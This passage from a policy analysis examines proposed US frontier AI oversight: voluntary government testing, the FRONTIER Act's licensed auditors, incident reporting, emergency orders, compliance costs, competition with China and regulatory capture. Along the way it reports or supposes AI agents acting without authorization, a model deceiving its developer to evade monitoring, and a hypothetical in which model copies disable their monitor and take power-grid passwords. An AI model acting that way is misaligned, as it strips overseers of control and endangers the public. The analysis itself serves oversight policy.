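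The centers would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already funds much of their work. They could catch technical errors, but they would be in a poor position to object if officials used the tests to favor one company. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would make favoritism easier to spot.

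### The case for keeping tests voluntary

The administration argues in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* that private companies lead the world in AI and the government should work with them instead of burdening them with rules. A more practical argument for voluntary testing is that the science of testing is young, and officials can change a voluntary procedure in a week, while a statute might fix today's methods in place for years. A company may also show more to a partner than to an inspector who can block its next product. Compulsory review might also cause delays.

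Voluntary testing has had some success. At least five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI or NIST, though no law required them to. BGR calls the June framework a workable starting point, which seems fair for companies that want to cooperate.

Voluntary testing does not cover companies that decline it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers do not take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline, so a serious gap can remain even when most developers participate. An executive order can also be short-lived. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set some similar tasks, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

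It is also unclear how voluntary the present system is. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Companies invited to submit their next models will remember that, so they may be cooperating partly out of fear of what the government would do if they refused, rather than in the spirit of partnership that supporters describe. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the cooperation comes from fear.

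Congress could make access compulsory but leave the methods to the testers, which would close the largest gap and keep most of the flexibility. Developers would have to give notice of new models, including those for internal use, and let officials examine them, but the law would not specify which benchmarks to use. Companies would probably volunteer less than they do now, though Congress could limit this by punishing concealment rather than bad scores.

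## Licensed private auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private auditors to check developers and give the government an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. A bipartisan group introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would hire an outside auditor to check that they follow their own frameworks. The very largest would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private auditor, to judge whether those frameworks are good enough.

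The bill began as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft that also covered job training, fraud and research. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July essay, notes that the frontier provisions of the 269-page draft became a bill in seven weeks. In the June draft, a single licensed auditor would have checked both compliance and adequacy. The July bill splits that work between two kinds of auditor and drops the draft's whistleblower protections. It also adds a section on emergency orders, which the draft's table of contents does not list.

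### What a developer has to publish and report

A large developer would have a year after the law is enacted to publish a frontier AI framework, and would then have to follow it. The framework would have to set capability thresholds and explain how the developer tests its models against them and acts on the results. A developer that significantly changes its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. This rule alone would not have changed much when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because the company publicly explained that decision.

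The framework must also cover the security of unpublished model weights, but the bill sets no minimum level. As under the state laws, a truthful description of weak protection would be enough. Any minimum would come from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. These must cover weight security, but the Under Secretary could require SL3 immediately and SL4 for models above some level of hacking ability, or require only a clear description.

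The bill leaves the debate's central question, how much protection a given capability requires, to a future official. That flexibility has advantages, but the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and a developer's lawyers would probably cite that word if they challenged an ambitious security rule in court.

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Incidents include unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

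The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so it's unclear which incidents companies would have to report. If the unauthorized agent activity that OpenAI's staff saw in late May 2026 was a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it to the government about seven weeks before the Hugging Face break-in came to light. It would not have had to report a fault in a test environment. It's also unclear whether the rule would cover the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted. Anthropic reported them more than a week after finding them, well past a 72-hour limit, but it could argue that a model filling in a public web form had not escaped anyone's control.

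The June draft had a broader category, a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. It would have covered more early warnings but, read literally, might also have covered every successful jailbreak. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the July bill, wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in.

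Large developers would also send the department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This is one of the bill's more useful features, because almost nobody outside the companies sees those models now. But about eight weeks passed between OpenAI's first warnings and its alarm, so a quarterly summary could have missed the whole episode. The summary also depends on the developer's own assessment, which can't include a danger that nobody at the company has recognized.

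### Compliance and adequacy

In the annual compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

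An audit like this would have helped in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI and The Midas Project interpreted the same ambiguous framework differently. An auditor without a stake in the release could have examined the text and the actual safeguards and published an opinion. An audit would have helped less with the Hugging Face break-in, unless OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor internal tests.

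The IVO's job is to catch that kind of omission. A very large developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including systems for internal use. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. If the IVO later concluded that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. At the current pace, models' time horizons roughly triple in six months, so a finding could become outdated before the next report.

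After each report, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to say whether this is enough, and the company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary. The process mostly ends there, and the bill sets no penalty for doing too little. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill the gap, but the clause on fines doesn't mention those rules.

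A company therefore risks $1 million a day for breaking a strict framework but only an embarrassing report for following a weak one, at least until the danger becomes an emergency. This gives companies a reason to promise little, much as the law on deceptive advertising does. Strong minimum requirements for frameworks would remove most of the problem. If the minimum is weak, the IVO's opinion can influence companies mainly through publicity.

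### The adequacy test

An IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The simplest reading is a comparison of expected values. A model passes if

B > p·L

where B is the expected benefit over a year, p is the chance of a catastrophe that year, and L is the loss it would cause.

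Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and the only catastrophe to consider would cost $500 billion. The model passes as long as the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 20/500, or 4%.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 billion | Fails |
| 3% | $15 billion | Passes |
| 1% | $5 billion | Passes |

Under this reading of the test, a developer whose risk is 5% must reduce it but can stop at 3%. If spending another $100 million on security would cut the risk from 3% to 1%, it would save $10 billion a year in expected losses, a hundred times its cost, but the test would not require it. A 3% yearly risk also adds up to about a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years. A company could therefore pass every assessment and still underinvest in the way described earlier. A better test would also require the developer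 to have taken every precaution that saves more than it costs.

The test is also more lenient toward more useful models. With $200 billion in expected benefits, the example model would pass even if it had a 39% chance each year of causing the catastrophe. Hardly anyone would call that risk acceptable, and an auditor probably could not do so in a report, so IVOs would likely look for a stricter reading of the test.

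Suppose an IVO can say only that the yearly risk is between 0.1% and 10%, which would be fairly precise for an event that has never happened. The expected loss is then between $500 million and $50 billion. If the benefits are $20 billion, the model passes on the low estimate and fails on the high one. An IVO that takes "ensure" to mean it must be sure the benefits are larger would have to fail the model, while one that uses a middle estimate of 1% would pass it.

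Benefits are nearly as hard to estimate. The bill doesn't specify whether they include the developer's profits, or whether to count only what the model adds beyond similar rival products. Most of the information would come from the developer, which has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have trials that measure both. An AI auditor would have test scores and some incident reports, and would rely heavily on judgement. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so two licensed IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer could choose between them. A rule such as "SL4 once a model can complete a realistic network attack" would be far easier to audit. The general test is still worth having as a backstop because it covers dangers that specific rules miss.

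### Who pays the auditors and whether there are enough of them

The bill has the developer "retain" its IVO, so the developer would choose and pay its auditor, as in Illinois. The IVO must also show that it is independent of the AI industry, which is hard when developers pay their auditors and only a handful of companies are large enough to need one. An auditor with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left.

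The bill has some protections against lenient auditing. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. An IVO would lose its licence if a developer it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives auditors a reason to be strict, but it may also encourage them to recommend dozens of precautions so that, if a problem emerges, they can show they had recommended the relevant fix.

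Lawsuits would give auditors little reason to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one disaster could cost thousands of times their fees. But the bill protects a careless auditor almost as well as a careful one. Congress could instead cap damages for negligence at a multiple of the auditor's fee.

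Nobody knows whether enough qualified auditors exist. The best recent comparison is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which took three researchers six days on site and covered only part of the incident. An IVO would have to examine a whole company continuously. If that took 20 specialists for each of five developers, the country would need 100. The developers and CAISI would try to hire the same people. An IVO may subcontract specialized work, such as testing data center security, which would help.

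Demand for auditors may rise well before Congress acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois's annual audits will add to that demand.

A shortage would also delay the federal system. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. Suppose Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules took 180 days and the first licence took another six months. The developers would then have until about March 2029, when models' time horizons would be a hundred times as long if they kept growing at the current pace. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number,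 capacity and independence of IVOs, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

### One case under the emergency power

Suppose a very large developer is using an unreleased model to write code. Its IVO discovers that copies of the model have switched off their monitor and obtained passwords to the control systems of several electricity companies. If the IVO concludes that the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage within days, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

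The Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral. The bill sets no deadline for a decision and requires no explanation for inaction. The Secretary can also act without a referral, so the emergency power could be used before the first IVO is licensed.

In this case the Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. The order can be limited, and this one bans any use of the model with network access but lets staff keep studying it on isolated machines. The days below are counted from the delivery of the order, and the dates of the final order and the lawsuit are invented.

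| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for notifying Congress |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 43 | The Secretary issues a final order, with written findings |
| 44 | The developer sues in federal court in Washington |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed |
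| 54 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 133 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the evidence and prove it is adequate. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also decides the case. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time, and must lift the order once the danger has passed.

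Courts cannot review or suspend a provisional order until there is a final one, unless the developer challenges the constitutionality of the law. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45, an ordinary court might never examine it, although the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would therefore assess whether the Secretary had reasoned properly from the evidence, not how dangerous the model was.

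The delay is defensible in a true emergency, since a judge who mistakenly suspended the order could not undo an attack on the power grid. It is harder to defend when the emergency is doubtful, because at the current pace competitors' time horizons would grow by about a third during a 45-day shutdown and more than double by day 133.

The definition of an emergency makes doubtful cases more likely. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary could use the emergency power against almost any seriously dangerous model. Congress could prevent this by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a set period, such as 90 days.

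### Penalties

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing or running a frontier model without registering | $10,000 a day |
| Breaking the rules on frameworks, compliance audits or incident reports | $1 million per violation per day |
| Failing to hire an IVO or cooperate with it | $1 million per violation per day |
| Violating an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day |
| Willfully violating an emergency order | $1 million fine per violation and ten years in prison |

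A $10 million penalty is about a tenth of what Anthropic recently spent each day on computing and infrastructure, so a company in a close race might consider paying it. Executives would be less willing to risk prison, and a court could also order the company to comply. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports could sue over the $1 million violations, so enforcement of those rules would not depend entirely on the federal government.

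The bill would also restrict the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. When the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it set its own procedure. Under the bill, a developer could ask a court to block such an action. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals.

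Such limits can go too far. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### After the weights are public

An emergency order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, the order can make it stop distributing them, but copies already downloaded remain. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so a single connection could download it 16 times in the 72 hours an IVO has to make a referral.

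The bill extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It does not bind someone unconnected to the developer who has already downloaded the weights and is fine-tuning them. A foreign developer might ignore the order.

The government would therefore have to act before publication. Under the bill, a developer that releases the weights of an existing model would usually have to publish a report on the risks, but it could publish the report and the weights at the same time. A notice period of, say, 30 days for the most capable models would give an IVO time to object and the Secretary time to issue an order. It would also delay harmless releases of those models, so it makes sense only for models that have already shown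 a dangerous capability in tests.

### The later bills

Representative Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act addresses several of these weaknesses. It would add corrective orders, so officials could require a company to fix a problem that is serious but not yet an emergency. This is probably the most important change, because under the July bill a company faces no fine for failing to follow an IVO's recommendations. The revision would also guarantee access for evaluators and require reports of near misses. A near-miss rule would suit what OpenAI's staff saw in May better than an argument over the meaning of "loss of control".

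The revision also considers having the government assign evaluators to companies. If developers paid into a common fund rather than paying auditors directly, an auditor could report problems without losing the client. However, assignment would give officials more influence over the auditors, and a developer might get one that knew little about its systems.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would also require frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill's emergency authority would apply when models "pose a serious and immediate danger". That wording is closer to the ordinary meaning of an emergency than the July bill's definition is. The sponsors moved from an outline in November to a discussion draft in early December.

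Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and, according to Hashim and colleagues, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. They consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills, though all three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The choice between them is partly about who bears the burden of uncertainty, because a licensing system would keep a model off the market when the evidence is unclear, while the FRONTIER Act would let it stay.

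Another proposal from July 2026 is known as the "kill switch" bill. The nickname is a reminder that a developer must be able to stop a model when ordered to, which the FRONTIER Act largely assumes. The British institute shut down its misbehaving agents within an hour of noticing them. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster, which more determined agents could have used to interfere with a shutdown. The Under Secretary could require developers to practice shutting down their most capable models, with the IVO present to time the shutdowns.

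## The objection from cost and lost innovation

Critics object that federal oversight of frontier AI would cost too much and slow useful work. They have at least four effects in mind: developers would spend money on compliance, they would have to wait before releasing models, some smaller firms would never enter the market, and people would receive benefits later. Most published estimates cover only compliance spending, which may well be the smallest of these burdens for a leading developer.

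### What compliance costs

Rinehart (2025), who writes for AEI, argues in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that supporters of AI safety laws play down compliance costs and "shouldn't be so dismissive." Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025 and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. That draft required regular outside audits, which the final law does not. The method is weak because the models had no records of hours actually worked. Rinehart acknowledges that the wide range reflects real uncertainty.

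The US government has estimated the compliance burden of a narrower rule. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to it every three months. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each if 15 companies had to report. Business groups said the figure was far too low, and one chief executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. That is about 20 times the official estimate, since 333 hours would cost about $34,000 at $101 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California study that Rinehart cites. Official estimates of paperwork are often poor. A 2018 federal review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than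 12 million hours.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) uses the most detailed method. The group, which favors stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's 2023 proposal for general-purpose models, a demanding version that predates the final law. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and about €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It also assumed that internal evaluation takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 operations, the estimated total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of a €2 billion investment.

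That percentage is too low, because the €2 billion includes the full price of chips that the company can reuse for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 explainer, cites expert estimates that a training run at the threshold costs "in the high tens of millions of dollars." If the run costs $80 million, the same compliance work adds about 2%.

Critics often cite a much higher figure. Fortune's op-ed *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) says compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives 17% and €400,000 as upper estimates for projects that the EU's AI Act affects. The op-ed's examples are rules on uses of AI, such as hiring tools, which small companies often make. A €400,000 bill is 17% of a €2.4 million project but about half a percent of an $80 million training run.

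Another objection is that the money buys nothing. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst for a technology trade group as saying that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm." Anthropic answered that the law would only formalize what it and other AI companies already did. If so, the law costs little, but it also adds little protection beyond keeping companies from weakening those practices. A rule that brought developers up to SL4 would improve security more, but it would cost far more than any of these estimates, which leave out new buildings and isolated networks.

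### A $10 million bill in proportion

Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million a year. Twenty auditors at $250,000 each would account for half of that, and the company's own compliance staff could account for the rest. This estimate is probably too high for a developer that is only "large" under the FRONTIER Act, because it would not need a licensed auditor. The table shows the burden on a company that barely meets the bill's tests, assuming its three-year totals are spread evenly across the years.

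| | "Large" threshold | "Very large" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly development spending | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
| $10 million as a share of that spending | 3% | 0.3% |
| Yearly revenue | $17 million | $1.7 billion |
| $10 million as a share of that revenue | 60% | 0.6% |
| Cost of a 2% loss in research productivity | $6.7 million | $67 million |

The 3% figure is modest, but the company at the lower threshold might have to ask investors for the money, because compliance would take more than half its revenue. At the upper threshold, the main burden is lost research time, because auditors need to interview engineers and security rules slow ordinary experiments. Nobody has measured how much this reduces research productivity, but a reduction of only 2% would lose the company almost seven times what it spends on compliance.

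The bill also creates a small perverse incentive. The House text counts spending on security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a company that spends more on protecting its models moves closer to the next tier of duties. A laboratory that spent $900 million on building models and $100 million on securing them would meet the spending test for a large developer. Congress could easily exclude security and evaluation from the total.

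### Delay before release

The draft of the June 2026 order allowed 90 days for review, and the version President Trump signed allowed 30. Some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that industry still feared the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

At the current pace, the best models' time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days, 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90 days, so a review of each length would delay about that much improvement. A company that releases every model 30 days late stays 30 days behind where it would have been, because it can train the next model during the review. The delay would grow from one model to the next only if the company needed revenue or customer feedback from one model before it could build another.

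Much of the review can also run alongside the company's own testing. If both start together, the review adds only the days it continues after the company's tests end. With 21 days of company testing and a 30-day review, the extra wait is nine days. The June order allows the review to start this early.

In practice the saving would be smaller. Developers keep adjusting a model in the last weeks before release, so officials would have to recheck the final version. The same engineers would also have to help both sets of testers. The public would wait longer than 30 days if the order's "trusted partners" needed time to repair their systems first.

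This objection applies more to bills that require testing or approval than to the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer publish its risk report on the day it releases the model. In the best recent example of a delay, OpenAI waited about 12 days for the government to clear GPT-5.6, with no statute in place. The wait was short, but OpenAI had no legal deadline to rely on. A law could allow release whenever officials miss a deadline, but an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through unexamined.

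### Benefits that arrive late

*The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, argues that private investment in AI compounds into "durable productivity gains" and that constantly shifting compliance rules are "a self-inflicted competitiveness loss." The compliance estimates leave out this loss, which could be much larger than the cost of compliance.

In the earlier example of the auditors' adequacy test, a model brought $20 billion in benefits a year. A 30-day delay would cost about $1.6 billion if people had no substitute, but they can usually keep using the previous model. If a quarter of the benefits depend on the new model, the loss is about $410 million. To justify that loss, the review would have to reduce the probability of a $500 billion catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points.

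A good test of an unusually dangerous model might well justify the delay it causes. A test of a translation model almost certainly would not, which is a strong reason to hold back only models that have crossed a capability threshold. Critics can also fairly point out that officials get blamed for disasters but rarely for delays, because nobody can name the patient who would have received a treatment a month sooner. Developers have the opposite bias because they earn money from a release.

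### Smaller firms

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee that small technology companies "struggle with the confusing and costly compliance requirements." The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in such companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills impose complex procedures that do not meaningfully improve safety.

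Few small companies can afford to build frontier models, with or without regulation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of current frontier training programs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A $10 million compliance bill is at most 1% of the projected cost. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test would also exempt small companies from the framework and audit requirements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which rules cover only models that are expensive to build, to limit barriers to competition.

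A fixed compute threshold will cover more small firms as chips get cheaper, unless officials raise it. Some duties may also burden a startup more than a large company. *More on SB 53*, a critical essay, points out that California's whistleblower protections cover frontier developers of every size. It raises the concern that employees could use them to block layoffs, which a startup may need to make quickly to survive. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision.

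According to the Washington Examiner op-ed, several studies link the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. This is evidence that compliance costs can deter entry, but the GDPR applies to two-person app makers as well as to Google, so it is stronger evidence against broad AI laws than against one limited to a few dozen models. The Fortune op-ed, which describes the failure of a startup called PerceptIn, also applies better to broad laws because it mostly discusses state rules on how businesses use AI.

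Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in a Carnegie Endowment paper that rules on uses of AI are often much more onerous than rules on models. Small firms could therefore end up worse off if Congress rejected frontier rules and legislators regulated hundreds of uses instead. Even some skeptics of regulation want a federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says such a law could help consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

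### Competition with China

The argument about China is that American companies have too small a lead to risk any delay. Recent estimates differ on the size of that lead and on whether it is shrinking. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

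The percentages measure differences in performance, so they cannot be compared directly with a 30-day review. A 3% difference might take a few weeks to close on one test and a year on another. Estimates in months are more useful, but most compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is only a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States, since some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train on.

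| Lag behind the best closed American models | Share of the lead equal to 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12% | 25% | 74% |
| 6 months | 8% | 16% | 49% |
| 9 months | 5% | 11% | 33% |

A 90-day wait could use up most of a four-month lead. A 30-day wait would be a real loss but would leave most of the lead intact, and the nine extra days in the earlier example would use about 7% of it. These figures leave out a model's value to the United States during the review, when the developer can use it for research and the government can use it for defence. Chinese companies that copy American models by distillation would also have to wait for the release.

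The commercial risk is more serious. Foreign customers who need a model now may choose a Chinese one, and if its weights are open, no American official can withdraw it. After the government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, a cautious foreign company had good reason to want such an alternative. Predictable rules would reduce that worry more than a somewhat shorter review would.

The United States can also lose its lead through weak security, because a rival that steals the weights of the best American model catches up to that model immediately. Suppose the lead is six months and better security slows American research by 5%, or 0.6 months of progress a year. On competitive grounds alone, the better security is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 0.6/6, or 10 percentage points.

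In the hypothetical example of underinvestment, the developer's own spending cut the chance of theft from 20% to under 3%, which is easily enough to justify the spending. But if SL5 slowed research by 20%, it would have to reduce the risk by 40 percentage points, so a company whose risk was only 20% could not justify it by this calculation. The calculation also equates a theft with losing the whole lead, even though the thief would still lack the chips and skills to build the next model. Competition is therefore a good reason for moderate security but a weaker one for the strictest kind, which must also be justified by the danger of misuse or sabotage.

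### Open-weight developers

The AI Alliance, a group of more than 190 organizations that promotes open development, warned before New York passed its RAISE Act that the law would "deter open source in the state." The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether it will. The worry has a solid basis, though, because a developer cannot perform some common duties once it has published a model's weights.

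| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Possible | Possible, but too late to stop the release |
| Keep the weights secret | Possible | Pointless |
| Watch for abuse and close accounts | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
| Report incidents | Possible | Only if the developer hears about them |
| Shut the model down | Possible | Impossible for downloaded copies |

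Recent legislation partly reflects this. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 does not, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The FRONTIER Act's security duty covers only "nonpublic" weights, and its reporting period for an incident starts when the developer learns of it.

If open developers are excused from duties they cannot meet, safety depends entirely on the tests before publication. Those tests should include attempts to retrain the model for harmful tasks, since some users will try this. The tests may also show that a model is safe enough to sell behind filters but too dangerous to publish. Refusing publication would put open developers at a disadvantage, but publishing such a model is riskier than selling filtered access to it.

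Stopping an American developer from publishing a model makes less sense when an equally capable Chinese one is already available for download. The ban would add little protection, and American researchers would switch to the Chinese model. The FRONTIER Act handles this case awkwardly, because its exception for publicly available information does not apply if the only other source is another foundation model. Congress could let officials consider what comparable public models can already do. The officials would need to check that the models were comparable, or each release could be used to justify a slightly more dangerous one.

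### The argument for waiting

Congress could also wait until it knows more. Rinehart argued in June 2025 that New York's bill focused on the model itself just as leading companies were moving toward outside filters, human oversight and live monitoring. If the law requires today's methods, companies may have to keep paying for them after better ones arrive. Compute thresholds ran into this problem early, when cheap reasoning models appeared.

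Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, replies that a law need not contain technical standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would choose their own methods and could lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. King concedes that the compute threshold is a weak point and wants officials to be able to lower it, or to extend the law to models that score high enough on dangerous-capability tests.

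Congress could also give the law an expiry date, which would force legislators to decide whether to renew it or let it lapse. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists no such date. Legislators can still revise a law that has no expiry date. The EU, for example, moved to relax parts of its AI rules, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

The bill requires yearly reviews of its rules on frameworks, but even that is slow for this technology, because time horizons now grow about tenfold a year and each new regulation has to go through public comment. Reviewers would also need better evidence than they have now. Congress could require developers to record the hours they spend on compliance and the days each review adds, and these records would replace estimates by language models.

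Expiry dates also have drawbacks, because Congress could let an AI law lapse, as it did the security program for chemical plants. A developer that expected this might delay building a secure data center in the hope that the requirement would lapse first. A developer that did build one would not get its money back if the standard later changed.

The case for waiting is weakest for rules requiring incident reports and access for testers, which cost little and are easy for Congress to repeal. It is stronger for secure buildings and special chips, where a mistake could cost billions, but developers have to start work on those years in advance.

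## The objection from regulatory capture and misuse of government power

A law that costs little can still do harm through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. Critics of federal oversight also fear nearly the opposite, that officials would use their power over AI companies to reward friends, punish critics or influence the information the public gets from models.

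### How capture works

The economist George Stigler set out the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*, where he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. His article became the standard reference for the idea, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

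The argument depends on how gains and losses are spread. Suppose a rule keeps new competitors out of the market for frontier models and so costs each of 130 million American households $5 a year, or $650 million in total. If five companies share the money equally, each gains $130 million a year, enough to hire many lobbyists. Few households would study a bill to save $5. A politician who sides with the companies therefore gets money and organized support, and loses few votes.

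Stigler expected industries would rather have government protection from new competitors than government cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Stigler also found that state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s tended to be lower where railroads carried freight over shorter distances and so faced the most competition from trucks.

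The theory has well-known weaknesses. Stigler admitted that his results were not robust in another test, which examined when states began to license occupations such as barbers and lawyers. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's faults. The economist Sam Peltzman kept the insight but softened the conclusion, according to Conversable Economist (2022). Peltzman noted that even rules with real safety benefits can favor large firms, since an established drug company can more easily afford the required trials than a small one. A frontier AI law could likewise make the public safer while protecting the leading developers.

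But large firms do not always win. Stigler found that politics tends to favor small firms in industries with many firms. The original oil import quotas equaled 11.4% of daily input for the smallest refineries but only 3.8% for the largest. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers spare small developers most duties, which fits this pattern better than the idea that incumbents wrote the law to keep others out.

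### Where a regulator would depend on developers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is most likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. A developer learns what a new model can do before anyone else, and CAISI sees the model only if the developer agrees.

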